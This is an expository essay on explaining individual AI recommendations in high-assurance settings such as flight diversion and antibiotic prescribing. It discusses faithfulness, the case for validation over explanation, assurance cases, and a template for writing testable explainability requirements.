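# Explaining individual AI recommendations in high-assurance settings: how the requirement changes with the domain and the user's expertise

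## What it means to explain one AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a choice in a particular case and leaves the decision to someone else. An individual explanation is an account of why the system gave that output in that case, rather than how the system works in general. The person deciding wants an explanation to judge whether to follow the recommendation, while an auditor or an injured party may want one later to find out what went wrong. These needs differ, and the requirement "the system shall explain its recommendations" specifies very little about how to meet either.

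Consider a pilot whose flight from Sharm El Sheikh is about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes Hamburg airport. A tablet in the cockpit proposes Hanover instead. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put professional pilots into this situation in a flight simulator. Their software scored every nearby airport with a weighted sum:

score = w₁·f₁(x₁) + w₂·f₂(x₂) + …

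Each x is a fact about the airport, such as the fuel left on arrival or the state of the runway. Each f turns that fact into a subscore, penalizing a missed criterion more than it rewards an exceeded one, and each w is a weight. The researchers tuned the function by hand rather than using machine learning, but they point out that with so many criteria it is still hard to work out exactly what put one airport ahead of another.

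A doctor admits a patient with pneumonia and orders vancomycin, an extended-spectrum antibiotic (one that also covers resistant bacteria). The ordering software estimates the patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the estimate is below 10%, a prompt proposes ceftriaxone, a standard-spectrum drug, and the doctor can accept it with one click or override it. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues tested this in a trial across 59 American community hospitals (*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, April 2024). Hospitals using the prompt cut extended-spectrum treatment by 28.4% compared with routine practice, without a significant change in length of stay or in time to intensive care. Doctors in those hospitals also received education and feedback on their prescribing, so the reduction can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

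The third recipient subscribes to a streaming service, which puts a Danish crime film at the top of the screen. This case is invented but will be familiar to anyone with a subscription.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish predictions, recommendations and decisions. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests an action, a product or a service, or proposes a decision for a human to evaluate. A recommendation that the system applies automatically becomes a decision.

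In the hospital, the prediction is the patient's risk of a resistant infection, the recommendation is ceftriaxone, and the decision is the doctor's click. The software recommends ceftriaxone when the predicted risk is below 10%, a threshold set by a panel of experts, not derived from the data. So a doctor who asks why the prompt appeared needs to know both why the model put this patient at, say, 6% and why 6% is low enough. Details about the model can't explain why 6% is low enough, because the threshold is a judgement about how much risk of undertreating a resistant infection is worth accepting to use fewer broad antibiotics. The prompt also depends on which antibiotic the doctor ordered. The software assesses the risk of MRSA for a vancomycin order and of resistant *Pseudomonas* for a cefepime order, and the same patient can fall below the threshold for one and above it for the other.

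For the subscriber, the prediction might be the chance of watching the film to the end, the recommendation is the film's place on the screen, and the decision is pressing play. If the service starts the film automatically, the service has made the decision under the Commission's definition, and "why did you recommend this?" is no longer quite the right question.

### One output or the whole system

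An explanation of an AI system can cover how it makes decisions in general or why it reached one particular outcome. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) compares the general kind to explaining how to bake a cake without referring to any particular cake, and says that people who ask for an explanation of a decision usually mean the reasons for that outcome. Computer scientists call the general kind global and the particular kind local, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 100 articles by Zhang, An and colleagues. The survey also found that researchers use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" more or less interchangeably, so a product's label is a poor guide to which kind of explanation it provides.

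For the diversion software, the global account is the formula with its weights. The local account is the list of terms that put Hanover first this afternoon and the reason Berlin ranked lower, which was slightly worse weather. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* offers a useful standard for local accounts, which should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. A pilot could then find out whether Berlin would have ranked above Hanover with a dry runway.

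*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook built around an AI recruitment tool, distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision, from process-based explanations, which demonstrate good practice in the design and use of the system. Process-based explanations cover neither the formula nor the case. For example, a hospital might tell a patient that it validated its prompt carefully. This may be true and reassuring, but it doesn't explain why this patient got ceftriaxone.

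### Explanation and justification

Suppose the pilot gets an accurate local account: Hanover met the criteria on fuel, runway and weather, and no other airport scored higher. Hanover is still a poor choice, because the other aircraft bound for Hamburg also need somewhere to land and the formula had no term for traffic. In the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover filled up.

An explanation of why the system gave an output differs from a justification for acting on it. A justification gives reasons, drawn from the inputs and the context of the case, that let a person judge whether to follow the recommendation. In the simulator, six of the eight pilots who had recommendations as their only AI support chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had a plain table of airports and no AI support. The groups are small, and the estimated sixfold increase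 in risk has a confidence interval of 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the experimenters had told all the pilots that the AI ignored anything not shown in the table. The pilots therefore had access to a true account of the scoring, including what it left out, but this was not enough to make most of the recommendations-only group consider traffic.

The film example shows the opposite failure. Suppose the service put the Danish film first because it had promised the distributor some promotion, and the caption reads "because you enjoy Scandinavian crime drama". The subscriber does enjoy it, so the caption gives a good reason to watch the film, but that reason played no part in the recommendation.

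The antibiotic prompt is less clear-cut. A doctor might defend ceftriaxone by saying that even brief exposure to extended-spectrum drugs raises a patient's risk of resistant infections later. This is sound medicine and part of why the investigators built the prompt. But it applies to almost every patient, so it can't explain why this patient triggered the prompt rather than another.

Writers disagree about how explanation and justification are related. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, a justification tells us why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a work of legal scholarship, is stricter. It treats the explanation as one part of the justification, which must also show that the decision was right and just. By that definition, the film caption is not a justification,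 because it leaves out the actual cause. The looser definition suits the pilot and the doctor, who can act well on a good reason regardless of what produced the recommendation. The stricter one is more useful to an auditor. Regulators already ask for some explanation and some justification. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses call for the categories of data behind an automated decision and the reasons those categories are pertinent.

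Explaining AI recommendations is an old problem. MYCIN, which *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* dates to 1975, proposed antibiotics by applying rules its programmers wrote. Many expert systems of that generation explained their recommendations by putting their rules into words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that this proved inadequate and that developers began to supply justifications, which researchers credited with better adoption. The same review warns that justification can become persuasion.

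### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also be described by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. These are the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, and they remain in use. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's example is a system with a separate text generator that learned from explanations written by people. The generator produces what a person might say, which may not match what the system did. The film caption is this type of explanation.

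Faithful explanations can also be implausible. The diversion software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red because the runway fell short of a criterion. The marking accurately reflected the software's evaluation, but pilots thought it silly because the braking conditions were fine. Many still found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers often score plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with those a person would have highlighted, or by asking people what they think of the explanation, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes. Neither method examines the system's internal workings. Researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and their conclusions can vary with the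 task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) traces a similar imbalance in favor of plausibility, in language models' explanations of their own answers, to how developers train the models.

### Source, depth and scope

The word "faithful" is not specific enough for writing a requirement. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) offers three dimensions for specifying what kind of explanation an application needs. The paper appeared in the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* in 2018 but was not posted to arXiv until February 2026.

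The dimension they call source concerns where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that made the decision. The alternative is one that somebody, or some other piece of software, constructs after the fact. Reading off the terms of the diversion formula is introspective; the film caption is after the fact. (Methods for producing either kind come later, under deriving explanations from inputs.)

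The depth of an explanation is how far back it goes. It may cover only how the system used its inputs, or it may also cover how the system learned its model. A shallow explanation might tell a doctor that a previous resistant infection raised a patient's estimate. A deeper one would add that the estimate is based on records of 199,903 patients at 140 hospitals, and that the model also uses how often each hospital's cultures grow resistant bacteria.

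An explanation's scope is whether it justifies one decision or teaches the user something more general about the model. "Justifies" here describes only what the explanation covers, not whether the reasons are good. The antibiotic trial included both scopes. The prompt dealt with the patient on the screen, while separate education sessions taught doctors how the software calculated its risk estimates.

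A model can be traceable without offering introspective explanations. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a model that must learn whether one quantity, y, is larger than another, x. A decision tree, which asks a series of if-then questions, can only approximate the diagonal boundary between the two cases with a staircase of small rules. Anyone can trace the rules the tree actually applied, but a person would learn about as much from them as from the weights of a neural network. On Sheh and Monteath's definitions, such a tree supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations in terms of x and y. The hospital's risk models are also trees, so a patient's path through the questions is easy to print out, but a doctor may or may not learn anything from it.

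Sheh and Monteath propose that their three dimensions cover the full space of explanations. The dimensions cover what the system can produce, but none of them obviously covers the traffic at Hanover.

### What context adds to the inputs

The inputs are what the system received, and the context is everything else relevant to whether the recommendation is good. A justification usually needs some of that context.

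Goals are part of the context. Pilots in the Hamburg scenario who asked what their airline preferred were told it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed the pilots afterwards, only three wondered why the software had given a particular recommendation, while seventeen wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserves. The researchers sum up the prevailing question as "How does the information fit my intention?"

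Data sources matter because an accurate record can still be incomplete. The antibiotic model used only one hospital company's records, so it might have missed a resistant infection treated elsewhere. A low risk estimate is based only on those records, and a doctor who has just learned that the patient was admitted elsewhere last year has information the model lacks. In a follow-up, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) note that doctors in the trials could overrule the prompt for any reason.

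What counts as a good reason depends on how urgent the situation is. In another of the simulator scenarios, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, in Portugal, a difference that would hardly have decided the choice without a patient on board. Fourteen of the 32 pilots said they would generally prefer to divert to Faro, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca.

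Other facts never reach the system, such as the traffic or the eight-year-old sitting next to the subscriber tonight. An account of the inputs, however faithful, cannot mention these facts. It can only show what the inputs were, so that the recipient can notice what is missing. Whether recipients notice depends on what they already know, which is one reason Besold (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, separates explanations from causes. Unlike a cause, an explanation has to involve somebody's knowledge, and it depends on the context in which someone asks for it.

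### High-assurance settings

A bad diversion or a badly chosen antibiotic can kill people, whereas a bad film only wastes a subscriber's evening, and this difference changes what people are entitled to demand of the system. *High Assurance FLOSS*, a paper on open-source software, notes that "high assurance" has no single universal definition and supplies its own. The core idea varies less than the definitions. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes assurance as confidence that a system will work as required and not cause harm, based on justified beliefs about the system and its surroundings. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that the grounds for confidence must hold throughout the system's life, within the scope its makers defined for it. Developers often present those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by test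 results and analyses.

A high-assurance setting is one where errors can cause grave harm and where somebody demands evidence of safety, both before the system is used and during its use. These conditions depend on the setting rather than the algorithm. The weighted sum that ranked Hanover would be harmless if it ranked films.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants the evidence to be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system, and the level of explanation to fit the safety and operational context. It says that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Users under time pressure, such as a pilot with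 half an hour of fuel left, can rarely verify much.

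## Deciding whether each recommendation needs its own explanation

If a pilot can't check a recommendation before acting on it, the pilot needs another reason to rely on it. A developer can test the system thoroughly and leave individual outputs unexplained, add explanations to a complex model, or build a model simple enough for people to read. All three approaches require testing, since an explained system can still be wrong. The developer therefore has to decide what an individual explanation would add to a system that has already passed its tests.

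Most of the debate over whether each recommendation needs its own explanation comes from medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They describe a reliabilist camp, which puts tested accuracy first, and a principlist camp, which wants to add explainability to the principles of medical ethics, alongside autonomy and justice.

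### The argument for validation alone

The reliabilist argument starts from how medicine already works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Good evidence that the drugs worked was reason enough to use them.

Reliabilists add that a convincing explanation of how something works can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. On this view, a record of similar recommendations turning out right is much stronger evidence for a recommendation than a plausible explanation of why it is right.

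The last premise is that requiring explanations can harm patients. A test that misses more disease or raises more false alarms does harm, so if the most accurate model available is opaque, a hospital that insists on an interpretable one accepts some of that harm. Reliabilists conclude that developers should validate a system for one stated task, compare it with current practice, and restrict it to that task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

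The antibiotic prompt fits this pattern quite well. A hospital could adopt it based on the trial results without asking why one patient's estimate was 6%.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply the theory of knowledge behind this position, which they call computational reliabilism. Suppose an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In symbols, the claim is roughly

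P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

This inequality supports more confidence in the reliable system, but it doesn't show how much more, or whether the next patient resembles the earlier ones.

Nor can anyone observe reliability directly, so Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of it from work on computer simulation:

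- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use;
- the judgement of experts.

The evidence for these indicators depends partly on where the system is used. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and in Copenhagen.

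Durán and Jongsma also object to adding explanations. To explain an opaque algorithm A, developers build a second algorithm P that displays what A is supposedly doing, perhaps as a heatmap over a scan. But P is also opaque to the doctor, who now needs a reason to believe it. This is a fair warning about heatmaps, but if a good record can justify trust in A without anyone seeing inside it, a good record can justify trust in P too, provided somebody has tested whether P describes A correctly. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, since they introduce computational reliabilism as a view that doesn't require transparency, yet later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

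The more practical objection is that the available explanations aren't good enough. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reviewed the main techniques and described how their failures can mislead decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use and recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead (roughly, testing on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere). *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 paper, still describes added explanations as unstable and only partly faithful to the underlying model, and warns that they can introduce further uncertainty.

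Explanations can also mislead the people who read them. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression of insight that an after-the-fact rationale can give. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize. That possibility is reason enough not to assume that an added explanation is harmless. The section on testing covers how to run such experiments.

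### Where average accuracy runs out

Validation measures a model's average accuracy, which may not apply to the patient a doctor is treating. Suppose a model is right for 96% of ordinary patients but for only half of a rare group that makes up 2% of admissions. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. A hospital could run an honest validation study, report that figure, and not know that the model is close to useless for the rare group.

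The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model is used in a new hospital. Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to other hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. They cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

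Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fault in the model and its training data, which open documentation of how developers built the system would expose. Doctors can then compare their patient with the training population, as they would with the population of a drug trial. That works for age or ethnicity, but less well for an odd combination of conditions, which a published summary is unlikely to list. But they are right that an individual explanation may not help much either, because a model can produce an ordinary-looking explanation for a patient unlike any it was trained on. A warning that such a patient falls outside the tested range would be more useful than a list of reasons.

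Reliabilists have more trouble with another example from the debate, in which a model of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct for the hospital records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it might have killed people. Further testing on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, since those patients received the same care. Reliabilists rightly answer that the model was accurate and that the mistake lay in using it for a different task. But somebody has to notice that the task has changed, and a doctor who reads "asthma: lowers risk" has a good chance of noticing.

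### What the recipient knows and the system doesn't

The doctor may also have information the model didn't receive, such as a resistant infection that another hospital treated last year. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses the same problem in criminal courts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Its score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that along with the score, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

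Blackman and Veerapen are less worried about opaque scores. Doctors already weigh clinical guidelines against everything else they know about a patient, even though about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors could weigh an opaque score in the same way.

But weighing requires knowing which information the score already includes. A doctor who knows about last year's infection should raise a 6% estimate if the model missed the infection, and leave it alone if the model counted it. Otherwise the doctor either ignores the infection or counts it twice. A list of the inputs the model used and their values for this patient may be enough to prevent this error. The list won't show how far to raise the estimate, which is why Rudin wants the whole calculation to be visible.

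Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma. Doctors who have other knowledge to compare with a recommendation can use the recommendation without an explanation, while doctors who have no such knowledge can't assess the explanation, so it is useless to them. The second claim seems right. The first shows only that doctors can manage without an explanation, not that they would decide equally well, and Blackman and Veerapen acknowledge that an explanation might help.

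Medical knowledge doesn't guarantee that a clinician can use an explanation. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a paper on a deep-learning system for sepsis, observes that arguments for explainability depend on clinicians having considerable technical and quantitative expertise. An experienced doctor who is shown a chart of model internals may find nothing in it to compare with the patient.

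### Who answers for the decision

A patient harmed by a wrong antibiotic will ask the doctor to account for it, and the model's average accuracy is an incomplete answer. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) examines the issue from medical, patient and other perspectives. It concludes that omitting explainability from clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine and may harm individual and public health. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have a professional obligation, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with those systems, even though they can't meaningfully understand how the systems work.

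Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans without being able to explain the machine. Blackman and Veerapen are otherwise sympathetic but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They argue instead that a good decision can have a bad outcome, so a court should ask whether the doctor's process was reasonable. The tested performance of an opaque system can be part of a reasonable process.

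The law may still change how doctors behave. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare two extremes: an "Oracle" that gives no explanation and an "AI Colleague" that does. They argue that explainability affects how liability is divided between the doctor or hospital and the manufacturer, and that it can reduce defensive medicine, in which doctors choose whatever is easiest to defend in court. Their argument is based on legal incentives rather than measurements of what doctors do.

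Explaining the algorithm covers only part of what a doctor has to justify. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both be justified in believing the prediction and both want to keep the baby safe, yet one starts antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the infection may never develop. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability can justify believing an output without justifying any particular action. The doctor also needs reasons for deciding which risks are worth taking, and those reasons would be missing even if everyone could understand the model.

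Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments against opaque systems are compelling only when the system acts autonomously. When a doctor makes the decision, they find no argument that makes explainability necessary. They also doubt that explanations will help doctors correct errors, citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. But their conclusion depends on the doctor as a safeguard, and the same evidence weakens that safeguard. EASA is stricter. It states that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants regulators to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

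### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would avoid much of this dispute by not building the opaque model. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it is consistent with what they know about the subject. The designers might limit the model to a few factors, or require that the estimated risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. What counts as readable varies with the domain.

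Rudin argues against adding explanations to opaque models because those explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even if the answers always agreed, the explanation could still be wrong, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. COMPAS may well not use race, but criminal history and age correlate with race in American data. A second model that did use race could therefore match the scores closely while misstating how COMPAS worked.

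This argument is strong against a second model that imitates the first across all cases, but weaker against an explanation of one output. The statement "with a dry runway, Berlin would have ranked above Hanover" can be exactly true or false of the diversion software without reproducing the rest of the formula.

Simpler models also reduce clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If each factor has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a model with five factors, the figure is about 5%.

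Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or test results. The best-known example is a model of three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. But reading the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions considerably.

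There is evidence on the other side. In the pneumonia research, the opaque neural network was the more accurate model, and the researchers accepted some loss of accuracy for one they could inspect and correct. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in analyzing images. Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument. Let A be all the algorithms that could do a task and E the explainable ones among them. Because E is a part of A,

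best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

so a demand for explainability can never raise the best achievable performance, and may lower it. This is correct, but the cost can be zero, and nobody building a system gets to choose from all possible algorithms. A team has limited data and time, and may find a better model because it can read its early attempts, as Rudin's did. The inequality and the New York experience are compatible.

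A developer working with tabular data should therefore build a readable model first and compare its performance with an opaque model's. If the opaque model is substantially better, the comparison shows how much patients would lose by using the readable one. Some loss of performance may still be worth accepting. According to Pearson's report for HealthExec, Babic and colleagues, who are skeptical of explainable AI in general, would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model where procedural fairness requires one.

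Readable models have their own limits. Anyone can read the diversion formula, and it still leaves out the traffic at Hanover.

### What explanations contribute to an assurance case

Whichever approach a developer chooses, the grounds for relying on it belong in the assurance case. The argument there starts with a main claim, such as "this prompt is safe enough for adult pneumonia patients in this hospital", and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The structure makes it easier to see where individual explanations help. For the antibiotic prompt, part of the argument might look like this:

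| Claim | What individual explanations contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training records resemble this hospital's patients | Very little | A comparison of the two populations |
| Risk estimates are accurate around the 10% threshold | Nothing direct | Tests on new patients, including patients from other hospitals |
| The model relies on medically sensible factors | Explanations of many cases, read together, can expose something like the asthma problem | Evidence that the explanations are true of the model |
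| Doctors reject bad recommendations | Information to check against the patient | Experiments showing that doctors do reject them |
| Investigators can reconstruct an error | The inputs and their effect on the output | A log of the model version and the doctor's response |

Explanations strengthen some of these claims but can't establish the main one, because they provide no error rate. They also add work, because a developer who cites an explanation as evidence must also show that it is faithful to the model.

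In aviation, EASA's rule on fully and independently verified outputs means that checking can replace part of this effort. The rule appears in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. The paper describes the agency's approach and is not a regulation. The rule covers tools that approved organizations use, so it does not generally exempt cockpit systems.

An explanation does not independently verify a recommendation. If the diversion software shows that Hanover scored well on fuel, the pilot is still relying on the software's own fuel figure. Checking that figure against the aircraft's instruments is independent, but it covers only one criterion. A dispatcher who works out the whole diversion separately, from other data, comes much closer to what EASA describes. An explanation can help the person doing the checking work faster by showing which figures mattered.

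### Questions that settle the choice

The choice depends mainly on whether the recipient can check the advice, in the time available, with knowledge the system lacks.

Whether a recommendation needs its own explanation depends first on how much time the user has to act. A pilot who receives a collision-avoidance advisory has seconds to respond and can't evaluate reasons, so confidence has to come from testing and training beforehand. The system should still record enough for investigators to explain the advisory later.

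If there is time, the need for an explanation then depends on what the recipient could compare the recommendation with. A doctor who knows only what is in the electronic record, and has no independent view of the risk, can't do much with an explanation. Assurance then has to come almost entirely from validation, and effort is better directed at external testing and warnings for unusual patients. But a doctor who has just taken the patient's history should at least see which inputs the estimate used.

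It also matters whether the recipient is free to act on a doubt. If hospital policy or workload leads doctors to accept the system's prompts almost every time, the system is close to autonomous in practice, and even Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque autonomous systems compelling.

The Hamburg pilot has some time, knows about the other aircraft and is free to choose Berlin, so the diversion software should explain each recommendation. The subscriber can also check the Danish film by watching ten minutes of it, but a mistake would do so little harm that there is no safety reason to require an explanation.

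## Writing the requirement: who needs the explanation, for what, and how fast

Suppose an airline buys the diversion software and writes "the software shall explain its recommendations" into the contract. The supplier could deliver the full scoring formula, a chapter in the manual, or a caption as loosely connected to the ranking as the one under the Danish film. Each is arguably an explanation, so the airline would have little basis for rejecting it. A testable requirement has to state who must be able to do what with the explanation, and under what conditions.

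### Explainable to whom, and about what

Software engineers call a quality such as speed or security a non-functional requirement, because it describes how well a system works rather than which tasks it performs. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, treat explainability as a requirement of this type. They define it relative to an aspect of the system, a group of recipients and a context. Roughly,

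E explains X to group G in context C if any representative member of G who takes in E in context C comes to understand X.

By this definition, the diversion software could be explainable to its developers at their desks but not to a pilot with half an hour of fuel left.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) adds the means of producing the explanation. This can be the system itself, another system or a human expert, but an explanation that could exist only in theory isn't enough. An airline could therefore have a dispatcher explain the ranking by radio, provided one is always available and has the necessary data. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) use a very similar definition, in which an "explainer" gives information that enables someone to understand an aspect of the system in a particular context.

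*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) divides the general requirement into smaller ones. Something must produce the information, the information must contribute to the recipient's understanding, and a good explanation must be both correct and measurably helpful. Testers need to check correctness and helpfulness separately, since the film caption could be helpful but incorrect.

These definitions still can't serve as test specifications. They require *any* representative of the group to understand, so one confused pilot would make the software unexplainable, and no experiment could rule out such a pilot. A tester also can't observe understanding directly. The requirement needs a proportion of recipients in place of "any", and an observable action in place of "understand".

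### A template with seven fields

A developer can make both replacements by filling in seven fields:

- **Recipient:** the person's role, domain expertise, AI expertise and familiarity with the system.
- **Action:** the decision or check that the explanation must make possible.
- **Time available:** how long the recipient has to read the explanation and act on it.
- **Content:** the facts the explanation must include.
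- **Form:** where and how the recipient gets it.
- **Required faithfulness:** how closely it must match what produced the output, and how a tester can confirm the match.
- **Pass criterion:** the test result that counts as success.

Sheh and Monteath's dimensions help with some of these fields: depth and scope describe an explanation's content, and source is relevant to its faithfulness. The action should come early because it limits most of the other fields. If the pilot must decide whether to overrule the software, the explanation has to include what the software left out, even though that had no effect on the score.

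Suppose an aircraft diverts to Hanover on the software's recommendation and has an accident there. The pilot needed an explanation before choosing the airport, and an investigator needs one afterwards. The requirement might look like this, with illustrative numbers that a real airline would have to derive from its own safety analysis:

| Field | Pilot in flight | Accident investigator |
|---|---|---|
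| Recipient | An airline pilot trained on the software, with no AI expertise | A professional investigator with technical support, new to this software |
| Action | Accept Hanover or choose another airport | Establish why Hanover ranked first and whether the ranking contributed to the accident |
| Time available | 20 seconds to read, within a few minutes to decide | Weeks or months |
| Content | What put Hanover ahead of Berlin, any criterion Hanover misses, the age of the data, and a notice that the score ignores traffic | All inputs, weights and subscores for every airport, the software version, what the screen displayed and what the pilot selected |
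| Form | A short comparison on the tablet, with details one tap away | A time-stamped log that survives the accident, with a tool for replaying it |
| Required faithfulness | Every stated reason corresponds to a term in the score, and recalculation confirms every "if the runway were dry" statement | The logged version, run on the logged inputs, reproduces every score |
| Pass criterion | At least 90% of pilots identify the missing traffic check within 20 seconds, and they choose an overcrowded airport no more often than pilots with a plain table | An investigator who did not build the software correctly reconstructs 20 randomly chosen rankings |

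The pilot's pass criterion includes a comparison with a plain table because, in the simulator, most of the pilots who saw only recommendations overlooked traffic despite a warning about what the AI ignored. A developer who tested only whether pilots could repeat the warning would have passed that system.

The percentage also determines how many pilots the airline must test. If every pilot passes, the airline can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar pilots would pass once

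0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires n = 29. A single failure raises the number to 46. With eight pilots, the size of each group in the diversion experiment, even a perfect result would support only a claim of about 69%. If 46 pilots are too many to recruit, the airline should admit a weaker claim in the requirement rather than leave the number out.

One set of data can supply both explanations, but neither can replace the other. The pilot can't read the log in 20 seconds. The investigator needs the log because the pilot's summary omits most of the airports and the supplier may have updated the software by the time of the investigation. The log must also include the summary, because reconstructing the true ranking won't show the investigator what the pilot saw.

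### Choosing what to explain

The content field is easier to fill in with a list of the things people commonly want to know. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute provide one in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance that the recruitment workbook of the same title accompanies. It has six types of explanation:

- rationale, which gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language;
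- responsibility, which identifies who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a human review;
- data, which covers the data behind the decision and how the system used it;
- fairness, which covers the steps taken against bias and whether this person received equitable treatment;
- safety and performance, which covers the work done to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust;
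- impact, which covers how the organization considers and monitors the system's effects on the individual and on society.

A patient who asks why the hospital gave ceftriaxone probably wants the rationale and the data behind the decision. If the requirement names those two types of explanation, the hospital can't supply safety and performance information instead.

The guidance also lists five contextual factors that affect which types of explanation to put first. Domain matters because people expect more from a hospital than from a shop. Impact is how seriously the decision affects the person. The type of data matters partly because people may want to dispute or change social data, such as spending habits, while with biological data, such as a scan, they are more likely to want reassurance that the system is reliable. Urgency is how soon someone must receive or act on the outcome. Audience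 covers what the recipients know and whether any of them are vulnerable.

For urgent decisions, the guidance prioritizes explanations of impact and of safety and performance over explanations of the rationale. This suits a patient in an emergency department, who mainly needs to know what will happen next and whether the system is safe. But a doctor with one minute to accept or override a prompt needs a very short rationale, because good test results won't reveal that the model missed last year's infection. The guidance covers explanations for the people whom decisions affect, so a developer writing for doctors or pilots can use its factors but shouldn't copy its priorities.

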